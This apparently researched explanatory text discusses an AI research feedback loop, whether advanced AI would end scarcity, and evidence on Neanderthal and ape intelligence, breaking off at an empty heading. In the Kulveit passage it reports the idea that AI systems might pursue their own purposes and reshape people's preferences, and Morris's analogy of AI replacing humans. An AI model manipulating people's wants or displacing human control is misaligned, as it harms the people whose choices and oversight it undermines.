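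The 5% figure makes this sound closer than it is, because the simulation also assumes that people contribute nothing to software research. The economist Benjamin Jones has long argued that research as a whole is hard to speed up. In 2017 he, Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones pointed out that growth may depend less on the tasks an economy does well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve. If AI does nine-tenths of the work in a research project instantly and people take as long as before to do the rest, the project goes only ten times faster. Davidson and colleagues reply that these bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation keeps reaching new tasks fast enough, so the dispute is largely about how soon AI will take over the remaining human tasks.

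An explosion of this kind would fit awkwardly into either reading of history. Growth would accelerate again, as Hanson and Roodman might expect. But in every earlier acceleration humans had the ideas and did most of the work, and in this one they would not.

### Signs of the loop today

AI companies are trying to start such a loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they plan to use their AI models to develop the next ones. It is hard to tell from the pace of progress whether the loop has begun, because the companies have also been rapidly increasing their spending on chips and staff. To sustain the loop, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next improvement, so a one-off gain in researchers' speed is not enough.

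People's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers were doing on their own software projects. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. A follow-up with later tools suggested a real gain, but METR considered the new estimate unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for an experiment.

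National statistics showed nothing unusual up to 2025. Output per hour in American businesses had grown by about 2% a year since 2019, close to its average since 1947, and the world economy was growing by a little over 3% a year. These figures rule out an explosion under way by then, but they are much weaker evidence about the next decade, because a small sector can grow very fast without affecting the total. Christiano describes an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of output, it adds about 5 percentage points to growth, and a year or two later about 10. If it doubled every year starting from a thousandth of output, it would take about seven years to reach a tenth, and for most of that time its effect would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary boom. Hanson observes, though, that most industries that start out growing this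 fast slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them.

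## Would advanced AI end scarcity?

Advanced AI could end subsistence scarcity if its output reached the people who are still poor. It would not end economic or positional scarcity, although it would probably change which goods are scarce. The best-known forecasts of abundance are mostly about hunger, disease and the cost of living, and some of the forecasters expect certain things to become more expensive.

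### What the forecasters promise

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that labour drives the cost of most goods, so prices would fall sharply once AI and robots did the work. He asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. This is a forecast about subsistence scarcity. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he predicted intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase that Lewis Strauss, the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, had applied to electricity in 1954. Altman expects the price of intelligence to settle near the cost of the electricity behind it. Since people pay for electricity, intelligence would not be one of Robbins's free goods. In *Three Observations* (2025), he said that luxuries and a few inherently limited resources, such as land, might become much more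 expensive, so he doesn't expect positional scarcity to end.

Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, pairs Altman's slogan with Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Kirgis describes their shared hope that thought, kept scarce by the limits of human minds, will become abundant. Amodei's essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), is mainly about health and poverty. He thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. His dream scenario for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, which would make their economies about six times as large in a decade. He is less confident about progress on poverty than on disease, because corruption and weak institutions stand in the way.

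Elon Musk has made the strongest claim, telling an investment forum in November 2025 that work would become optional and money would eventually stop mattering. But he added that electricity and mass would still be constraints, so some economic scarcity would remain. Even without money, somebody would have to decide who got the electricity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more careful in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a thought experiment rather than a forecast. He supposes that machines can do all practical work and that humanity has managed the change well, then asks what people would do with their lives. He accepts that the desire to outrank others could survive such abundance.

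### Bottlenecks and cost disease

Cheap intelligence would not make everything cheap if production also needed something that stayed scarce. A bottleneck is an input or task that limits total output however plentiful everything else becomes. Suppose an economy does only two things, designing houses and building them, and that both matter equally. Let output be the harmonic mean of the level of design, x, and the level of building, z:

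Y = 2 ÷ (1/x + 1/z)

Both levels start at 1, so output is 1. AI then makes designers more and more productive, while builders work as before. The last column assumes that each group earns what its last unit of work adds to output.

| Level of design | Level of building | Output | Builders' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 99% |
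| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 100% |

Unlimited designs only double the number of houses. Most of the gain comes early, and all of it goes to the builders, whose total pay quadruples from 0.5 to 2. If the designers retrain as builders and double the amount of building, output doubles again to 4 and then stops growing.

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen found a real case of this in the performing arts in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Schubert's time. Factory workers' pay has risen with their output, and orchestras have to offer musicians similar rises or lose them to other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with radios. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects haircuts, nursing and teaching. The name is misleading, because a society that makes radios more cheaply can afford more concerts as well.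 But activities whose productivity grows slowly take up a growing share of spending, which holds back the growth of the whole economy.

However, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can do, could also control robots, and so build houses as well as design them. If machines raised the levels of both design and building tenfold, output would rise tenfold. The two-task example therefore describes an economy in which some essential task still depends on people. That situation could last a long time if robots improve more slowly than software.

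### When computing power becomes the limit

In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen after machines had learned every task. In his model, any piece of work can be done by either a person or some amount of computing power ("compute"). Compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from accessory work, which does not. He suggests energy, food, transport and science as likely bottlenecks, and crafts, fine dining and live performance as likely accessories. Machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth. People may keep some accessory work, because there are enough of them to do it cheaply.

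A worker is then worth as much as the compute she saves. If 100 workers can each do the work of one unit of compute, and each unit of compute adds one unit of output, the workers are together worth 100 units of output.

| Units of compute | Output | Wage per worker | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |

Workers never become useless, but growth no longer raises their pay, and almost all the income goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo writes that if half the population stopped working, "no one would notice". People who do accessory work earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, since otherwise firms would replace them.

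Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI. If 1% of them moved to a zone without AGI, they could produce as much there as they did before AGI. An efficient economy cannot gain from this move, so the wages they gave up must be at least as high as their old ones. He acknowledges that the argument fails if AI also uses a finite resource that people in the zone need, such as land. The argument also concerns total wages, not pay in each occupation. If the pace of automation depends on new software rather than the supply of chips, pay in an occupation may soar while it is one of the last that machines cannot do, then collapse when they can.

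The model does not include a timeline for any of this. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers could together perform about 10^21, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The estimate for computers dates from early 2023 and is now much too low, but matching eight billion brains would take at least 80,000 times that amount. Software may need far less computing than a brain to do a job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, so wages could lose their importance long before computers matched human brains in operations per second.

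### Copied minds and the return of Malthus

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines that scientists learn to scan a person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. He calls the result an em, short for emulation. Anyone with enough hardware could copy a skilled em as easily as a file. As long as an em earned more than it cost to run, somebody would profit by making another, so pay would fall until it barely covered hardware, power and cooling. Malthus made a similar argument about human populations, which he thought would grow until wages barely covered food and other necessities.

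Suppose that a copy costs $10 a day to run and can earn $100, and that each doubling of the number of workers cuts pay by 29%, as in the earlier example of crowding. Pay falls to $10 once there are 100 times as many workers. Total output is then ten times as high, but each worker earns a tenth as much. If running costs halve to $5, the number of copies quadruples and pay halves. A human population takes generations to grow this much, but a company could make the copies as fast as it could install the computers to run them.

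People competing for the same jobs would also earn $10 a day. Unlike the copies, they would need food and housing, which that wage might not cover. Hanson expects most humans to live on income from property instead, much as retired people do now. He thinks they could become very rich in an economy that doubles every month or so, provided they own some of it at the start.

Pay falls in the em example but not in Restrepo's model because the em example has more workers sharing a fixed supply of land, materials or energy. In Restrepo's model, only compute and labour limit production, so doubling the compute doubles the output, and each worker is worth as much as before. Settling other planets would only delay the fall in pay if copying continued unchecked. Even if a civilisation expanded at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, and a population that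 doubles at regular intervals would eventually outgrow it.

A law could keep wages up by limiting copies, but countries that allowed more copying would have cheaper labour. The argument about wages also applies to trained AI models, without any brain scans, because a developer can already run as many copies of one as its chips allow. Whether such an economy would be poor depends on whether the copies have needs and feelings. If they do, most of its inhabitants would live at subsistence, however rich the human owners were. If they are just software, paying only their running cost means that production is cheap.

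### Would people pay for a human maker?

Hanson and Restrepo both assume that a machine can replace a worker if it does the job well enough. Restrepo considers the objection that patients want a human therapist, and replies that enough compute could make up for what a machine lacks. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best available diagnosis because it lacked a human touch.

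In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas thinks that some goods are valuable partly because a person provides them. He calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which includes teachers, nurses, therapists, chefs and performers. As machines make other goods cheap, people's real incomes rise and they buy different things. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over three-quarters of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If that pattern continues, spending and jobs will move towards the relational sector.

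Imas also relies on experiments about exclusivity. In the first experiment in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023), 118 people in groups of four, six or eight wrote down the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. The experimenter then drew a random price, and everyone who had offered more than that bought a shirt at that price, so nobody gained by giving a false figure. In some sessions, a die roll had first excluded one to three people from taking part. The median offer was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others, although there were enough shirts for everyone who made an offer. When 274 people took part in an auction for a single shirt, excluding some at random raised the average bid by 78 cents, even though it left fewer rivals.

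These results suggest that people pay more for something when others cannot have it. The sums were small, though, and the results don't show whether the maker matters, because every shirt was the same. A later experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel comes closer to testing that. People bid for art prints that the experimenters described as the work of a person or of AI. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-made one by 21%. Imas concludes that buyers see anything an AI has worked on as easy to reproduce. But he gives no sample size, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that how many copies existed made "no difference" to the value of the AI prints, which doesn't match the 21% gain.

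*Beauty Is Human* (2026), which itself finds that people who love AI-generated art think a human made it, summarises earlier research on how labels change reactions to the same work. In one study, people liked the same paintings less and found them less beautiful and profound when the label named AI as the maker. In another, the label lowered ratings even though participants said they could not tell the works apart. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story and found that those who thought an AI had written it rated it lower but would pay just as much to finish it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam in which sales rose and human creators lost ground after an online image marketplace began to accept AI-generated pictures. A buyer who needs a picture for a brochure may not care who made it,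 so the human premium probably matters most for unique objects and personal services.

### New products and other scarce things

Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), accepts that a mild taste for human-made goods could in principle keep wages a large part of the economy. He describes people's satisfaction with a formula like this:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

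K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services and N measures the range of products that machines can make. The first part can never exceed N, because people eventually have enough of any fixed set of products. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit. If L stays at 1 and N starts at 10, the shares of spending are as follows.

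| Machine-made goods (K) | Share spent on human services if N stays at 10 | Share if N grows as fast as K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

If the range of products stays fixed, people will eventually have all the machine-made goods they want and spend nearly all their remaining money on services from other people. If new products keep appearing, human services will become a negligible share of spending. Trammell thinks history favours the second outcome. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend their growing wealth on singers. Instead, people spent it on new products such as cars and telephones. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the American economy today, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. AI could also invent new products itself.

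He adds that human services would compete for customers' time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even if it were free. Spending could also go to other scarce things, such as natural beaches and cleared flight paths for private jets, or to contests between firms or states, in which each side's weapons or lawyers matter only in comparison with the other's. Some rich people may compete to own the most capital, which requires no human services.

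Imas claims that jobs will move to the relational sector and that labour will keep a substantial place in the economy, not that wages will keep their share of national income, so part of the disagreement disappears. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. As the Mongolian example suggests, what rich people buy today cannot settle what everyone would buy after decades of new inventions. Trammell also told Patel that, in a sense, no product has yet been completely automated. About half of what Americans spend on computers and electronics still goes to labour, including labour at suppliers, so no earlier case shows how an economy behaves when machines make everything that goes into a product.

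Economists on both sides usually assume that stable human preferences determine what an economy produces. Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, questions this. AI systems might one day own property and spend money for their own purposes, and they would have no reason to prefer a human barista. They might also shape what people want, as parents shape the tastes of a five-year-old. People's preference for human-made goods could then weaken or strengthen to suit somebody else's aims.

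Kulveit also rejects the argument from comparative advantage, which says people will always find work because even an AI that is better at everything should concentrate on what it does best and leave the rest to humans. That assumes the AI's time is limited. If a firm can start another copy instead, it will pay a person no more than that copy costs to run, which might be thousands of times less than the minimum wage. At that wage, employing someone would be more trouble than it was worth. His objections serve more as reasons to distrust confident forecasts than as estimates of what will happen, and the first objection depends on AI acquiring property rights that it does not have.

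### Who would own the machines?

In the last row of the table for Restrepo's model, output per person is 100 but the wage is 1. Whether everyone has plenty depends on who owns the 9,900 units of compute. Everyone would be rich if each worker owned an equal share, but if ten people owned it all, the others would earn no more than before.

They might even end up worse off, because cheap manufactured goods do not create more land. Suppose the 100 workers live on 100 plots, and land always takes 5% of all spending. When output is 200, a plot costs 0.1, or a tenth of the wage. When output is 10,000, it costs 5, and nobody who lives on wages can afford one. The constant 5% is only an assumption, but the example shows how people could lose their homes while the economy grew fiftyfold.

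The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve. Trammell and Patel have argued that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that their case treats several separate questions as one, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. Durability matters because the owner of a chip that lasts five years has to recover its price in that time. Much of the income from the chip goes towards replacing it, so a large share of income for capital need not mean equally large fortunes.

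Restrepo mentions two remedies: paying everyone a dividend and treating compute as a public resource, like land. Altman proposed a similar dividend in 2021. Large American companies would pay 2.5% of their value each year in shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and the proceeds would go to every adult. He estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades, so such payments can last politically. Nobody knows whether they could survive as most people's main income, particularly if the government no longer needed those people's work.

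People in poor countries are likely to gain less from national schemes, because most of their governments have no large AI companies to tax. Imas warns that his argument fits rich countries best, and that countries that depend on exporting goods to richer ones may fare worse. Greater world output would not automatically help the poor either, since the world can already afford to lift everyone above the World Bank's poverty line and has not done so.

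### Cheap answers and expensive chips

The price of a fixed AI capability has fallen far faster than the price of light did. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, a fall of about 280-fold in two years. (A token is a short piece of text, usually less than a word.) Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

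Total spending has still risen, because people use more AI and switch to better models. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that yearly investment in data centres had nearly doubled since 2022, to half a trillion dollars. It expected data centres' electricity use, about 1.5% of the world total in 2024, to more than double by 2030.

The physical inputs to AI have become harder to get. In December 2025 the chipmaker Micron said it would stop selling memory directly to consumers so that it could supply larger customers, as demand from AI data centres surged. The next month the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary computer memory would rise by 55 to 60% in a single quarter. PJM, which runs the largest electricity grid in the United States, pays power plants to guarantee that they will be available, at a price set by auction. That price rose from about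 $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, largely because of expected demand from data centres.

These may be passing shortages, in Claassen's sense, because companies can build more memory factories and power stations. The history of computing gives some reason to expect the shortages to pass. Patel, citing the economist Charles Jones, notes that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. Trammell joked in the same conversation that Moore's law really means that the value of computation halves every 18 months. But Patel also notes that an Nvidia H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, costs more to rent now than three years ago, although newer chips are much better. If smarter models keep making each hour of computing more useful, compute could stay expensive for as long as Restrepo expects. The rental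 price of one chip over three years is weak evidence for this, since prices fell before they rose.

### Which kinds of scarcity could end?

There is a good case that advanced AI could produce enough to end subsistence scarcity. Food, heating, medicine and simple housing take labour, energy and materials, and machines that did most of the work could supply them to everyone at far less than today's cost. It is harder to promise that people's access to these goods would be secure. A worker whose skills others need has some bargaining power, whereas someone who lives on a dividend depends on a government continuing to pay it. If copied minds or data centres competed freely for land and energy, people without property could end up worse off in a much richer world.

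Positional scarcity would remain and might intensify. A good simulation could give everyone the view from a flat beside the park, and for some people that would be enough. The T-shirt experiments suggest that others would value the real flat more because most people couldn't have it. Rich people would also need to spend less on necessities, so they would have more money to bid for such things.

Economic scarcity looks the most likely of all to last. Some services may become free in practice, as translating a short letter nearly is, but computing power, energy and land would still have competing uses in every forecast described here. Time would too, because a person with many good ways to spend an evening must still choose among them, and the better the alternatives are, the more they give up.

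## Have humans always been the most intelligent agents on Earth?

"Always" is too strong if "humans" means only *Homo sapiens*. For most of its roughly 300,000 years, our species shared the planet with other humans whose brains were as large as ours, and nobody has shown that it was more intelligent than they were. It began to transform the rest of the living world only in the past 50,000 years or so, mainly through knowledge that groups had built up and passed on.

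### The other humans

The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. Our species shared the world with several other kinds of human until about 40,000 years ago, when the Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia disappeared. It has therefore been the only kind of human for little more than an eighth of its existence.

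| Kind of human | Where | Approximate dates (years ago) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo erectus* | Africa and Asia | 1.9 million to 110,000 | 600 to 1,250 |
| *Homo naledi* | Southern Africa | 335,000 to 236,000 | 460 to 610 |
| Neanderthals | Europe and western Asia | 400,000 to 40,000 | 1,200 to 1,700 |
| Denisovans | Asia | Over 200,000 to perhaps 40,000 | About 1,420 (one skull) |
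| *Homo floresiensis* | Flores, Indonesia | 100,000 to 50,000 | About 420 |
| *Homo sapiens* | Africa, then worldwide | 300,000 to today | About 1,350 on average today |

Brain size by itself is a poor guide to intelligence. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kilograms, roughly six times as much as ours. *Homo floresiensis* made stone tools with a brain no bigger than a chimpanzee's. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* provides similar evidence from a bird whose brain weighs about 15 grams.

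Equal brain size also does not prove equal ability. Neanderthals had heavier bodies and larger eyes than we do, and Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Robin Dunbar argued in 2013 that this left them less brain tissue for keeping track of other people. Their argument relies on estimating the size of brain regions from the size of eye sockets, a method other researchers consider unreliable.

### What Neanderthals made

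Archaeology gives more direct evidence of how Neanderthals thought. About 176,000 years ago, somebody broke off some 400 pieces of stalagmite and arranged them in rings more than 300 metres inside Bruniquel Cave in south-western France, beyond the reach of daylight. Neanderthals are the only humans known to have lived in western Europe at that time.

Neanderthals also made glue by heating birch bark into tar. Patrick Schmidt and colleagues compared two lumps of this tar from Königsaue in Germany with tar they had made themselves in several ways. In 2023 they concluded that Neanderthals had heated the bark underground with little air, a process that nobody can watch or adjust once it has started. They thought such a complicated method had probably developed over generations. At a French site, Bruce Hardy and colleagues found a scrap of cord twisted from three strands, whose maker must have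 followed several steps in order.

Neanderthals left very few pictures or ornaments, and their tools changed slowly. But *Homo sapiens* also left little art for its first 200,000 years, and in the Middle East the two groups made much the same stone tools. Most of Europe's famous cave paintings were made after the last Neanderthals died out, so comparing the paintings with Neanderthal remains means comparing people from different periods as well as different species.

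### Two genes and their limits

Geneticists can look for differences in ability that fossils and artifacts don't show. According to *Modern human changes in regulatory regions implicated in cortical development*, fewer than a hundred proteins contain a change that spread to all modern humans after our ancestors split from those of Neanderthals and Denisovans. Changes in the DNA that controls when genes are active may matter as much. FOXP2, a gene that affects speech, was a well-known candidate for a genetic difference, but *From fossils to mind* notes that Neanderthals and Denisovans shared our version of it.

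The gene TKTL1 seemed more promising. Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans*, compared the modern and Neanderthal versions, whose proteins differ by one amino acid. They added each version to the developing brains of mice and ferrets, and edited the gene in lab-grown clusters of human brain cells. Only the modern version increased the number of cells that go on to produce neurons in the outer brain.

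If the modern human change to the gene TKTL1 made people cleverer, people without it should be at a disadvantage. Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023), in *Comment on Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex*, pointed out that some people today have the supposed Neanderthal version. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, then found 62 carriers of that version among about 455,000 UK Biobank volunteers. In brain scans of five unrelated carriers, frontal lobe measurements mostly fell within the middle half of the range for 2,145 similar people without the variant. TKTL1 is on the X chromosome, so men have only one copy, and male carriers therefore lack the modern version entirely. Of the nine male carriers whose education was examined, four had degrees.

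The results make it unlikely that TKTL1 alone gave *Homo sapiens* a large mental advantage. But five scans are too few to rule out a small effect, and a living carrier has only one archaic variant in an otherwise modern genome.

Another gene, NOVA1, helps control how nerve cells use the instructions in other genes. Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, found the modern version in all but six of 650,058 human sequences, and saw signs that natural selection had helped it spread. When they put it into mice, the calls of pups and adults changed, but the ratio of brain weight to body weight stayed the same as in ordinary mice.

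Altered squeaks are weak evidence about the origin of language, and experiments on human cells have produced inconsistent results. *Brain organoids and genome editing* describes an experiment in which the archaic version of the gene slowed organoid development, but Tajima and colleagues report that another team, using different stem cells, did not see such effects. We can't tell from either gene whether a Neanderthal child with a modern upbringing would have struggled at school.

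### Why did the Neanderthals disappear?

The dates are hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance, that *Homo sapiens* was more intelligent. *Homo sapiens* lived at Skhul and Qafzeh, in what is now Israel, about 120,000 to 90,000 years ago, but Neanderthals lived in the same region later. Some of the first modern humans to enter Europe, around 45,000 years ago, also died out without leaving descendants there. If our ancestors had a decisive mental advantage, it took a very long time to have an effect.

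Population size may have mattered more. *On the antiquity of language*, which argues that Neanderthals could speak, estimates that they were about a tenth as numerous in Europe as the modern humans who followed them. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of between 50 and 5,000 people, with no competitors. Inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and random variation in births and deaths could together wipe out a population of any of these sizes within 10,000 years. But Neanderthals had been few for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be an odd coincidence if these factors alone had wiped them out just as *Homo sapiens* arrived.

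The climate swung sharply around that time, but Neanderthals had survived earlier cold periods. In 2020, Axel Timmermann simulated climate, competition and interbreeding together, and the simulated Neanderthals vanished at the right time only if *Homo sapiens* was better at getting food. That advantage could have come from cleverer individuals, but it could equally have come from warmer clothes or from friends in neighbouring groups who shared food after a bad hunting season.

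Some Neanderthals interbred with the newcomers. About 2% of the DNA of most people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals, and *Neanderthal-Derived Genetic Variation Shapes Modern Human Cranium and Brain* finds that people of European descent with more of this DNA have skulls slightly closer to the Neanderthal shape. If the two populations had simply merged when the newcomers were ten times as numerous, their descendants would have been about 9% Neanderthal. Natural selection removed some Neanderthal DNA and later migrants diluted it, but the difference suggests that absorption only partly explains why Neanderthals disappeared. The main causes were probably their small numbers and competition with the newcomers. A difference in intelligence may also have contributed, but this is unproven.

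Morris's argument depends on a stronger conclusion than this. He told 80,000 Hours that more intelligent species with bigger brains had replaced less intelligent ones "over and over again" in human evolution, and asked how the replaced species could have prevented it. He thinks people are now in the same position with AI, and that Neanderthals probably could not even have conceived of the threat *Homo sapiens* posed.

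Morris is right about brains over millions of years. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* describes a roughly threefold increase in brain size in our lineage. But there were long exceptions to the trend. *Homo naledi*, with a brain less than half the size of ours, was alive when our species appeared, and *Homo erectus* survived for well over a million years while larger-brained relatives evolved. Morris's example is the latest replacement, that of the Neanderthals by *Homo sapiens*, but *Homo sapiens* did not have the bigger brain. It would also be circular to call *Homo sapiens* more intelligent because it survived and then explain its survival by its intelligence. The Neanderthals' fate does show that a large brain and considerable skill do not protect a species from a rival.

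### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

Living apes make a better test of what sets people apart, because researchers can give apes and people the same problems. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. Each took 16 kinds of test, totalling three to five hours. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causes, and included tracking a reward as the experimenter moved it between hiding places. In the social tests, they had to learn from a demonstration, communicate, or work out what somebody was looking at or trying to do.

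| Percentage of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tests | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding attention and aims | 65 | 40 | 36 |

If people simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead in both groups of tests. But they only matched the chimpanzees on the physical tests, and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded in using a stick to pull in a reward, compared with 23% of the children. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, which they later use to learn everything else, including mathematics. They conceded that people may instead be better at understanding hidden causes of every kind, because the children beat the apes at several physical tests that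 required it.

Much of the social gap comes from learning by watching, which Herrmann and colleagues measured with only three trials. On the other two social categories alone, the children averaged about 69% and the chimpanzees 49%.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that studies like this one compare children and apes that differ in more than species. The children had grown up in families where adults pointed at things every day. The apes lived in sanctuaries, were up to 21 years old, and took the tests behind mesh or plastic screens. The researchers also recruited children and apes in different ways. In an earlier experiment on pointing, two apes raised by people performed about as well as the children. In another case, infants had appeared better than apes at gesturing towards things from a distance, but the apes' food was 6 metres away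 and the infants' toys less than 2. When Leavens and colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at about the infants' distance, roughly half gestured without moving closer, as the infants had.

These are serious objections to the size of the gap. Screens alone can't explain it, since the chimpanzees equalled the children on physical tests under the same conditions. But a test that depends on reading a human's gestures is bound to favour those who grew up with humans. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* also narrows the gap, describing chimpanzees that look towards where a person wrongly believes an object is, which suggests some grasp of what others think. Yet if apes do better after being raised by people, that also supports part of Herrmann and colleagues' case, because what an individual can do depends heavily on whom it learns from.

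### The collective brain

Because people learn from one another, knowledge can build up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. This is called cumulative culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in central Australia in 1861 in a place where Aboriginal people had long lived well. The explorers copied local people in making flour from nardoo, a fern, but did not follow the whole method of preparing it. Nardoo contains a substance that destroys vitamin B1, so they grew weaker even though they ate plenty of the flour. Aboriginal people had a safe way to prepare nardoo, although they knew nothing about vitamins either.

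Henrich calls a network of people who learn from one another a collective brain. In a model he published in 2004, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or insight. The average level of skill therefore changes in each generation by

β(0.577 + ln N) − α

where N is the number of people learning from one another, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and β is how much the copies vary. A larger group is more likely to include someone who improves on the original. Average skill stays level when

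N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is five times β, a group of 83 can maintain the skill. It takes about 620 people if α is seven times β, and about 4,500 if it is nine times β. When a group shrinks below the number it needs, the skill deteriorates and people may end up with something simpler. A population ten times as large as the Neanderthals' could therefore support more difficult techniques, even if its members were no cleverer.

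Pacific islands offer a natural test of whether larger populations have more complex technology, because the sea makes it fairly clear who belonged to which population. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing tools of ten island groups around the time Europeans first arrived, counting the kinds of tool and the parts in each. As Ridley explains, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, with more parts, but the pattern was loose. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds of tool, while Tikopia, with 1,500 people, had 22.

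Ten cases are very few, and later studies disagree. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that, across 40 small farming and herding groups, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in their total parts. Studies of hunter-gatherers have usually found no such link. Read (2012) rejected the link in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* after looking at Tasmania, Arctic hunters and the Pacific islands. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* points out that groups can also gain ideas from their neighbours, so a group's population may not measure the size of its collective brain.

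Henrich's main example was Tasmania. Kremer had also discussed its isolation and loss of bone tools. Henrich argued that its population of roughly 4,000 was too small to maintain what the first settlers knew. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute this kind of explanation. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a review of the archaeology found that Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools while making more complex things, including clothes and canoes. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, add that population size matters much less in such models under a different definition of complexity.

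Experiments haven't settled the question either. Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people play a computer game in which they made arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result with paper planes. When people could see one earlier plane, the designs flew further over successive rounds, but when they could see two or four, the designs didn't improve, perhaps because people couldn't remember so many details.

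The relationship between population and technology is thus uncertain, especially among foragers. Henrich's broader point, that people depend on inherited knowledge, is much better supported. Burke and Wills, for example, were intelligent men but could not survive by their own reasoning alone.

### When did human dominance begin?

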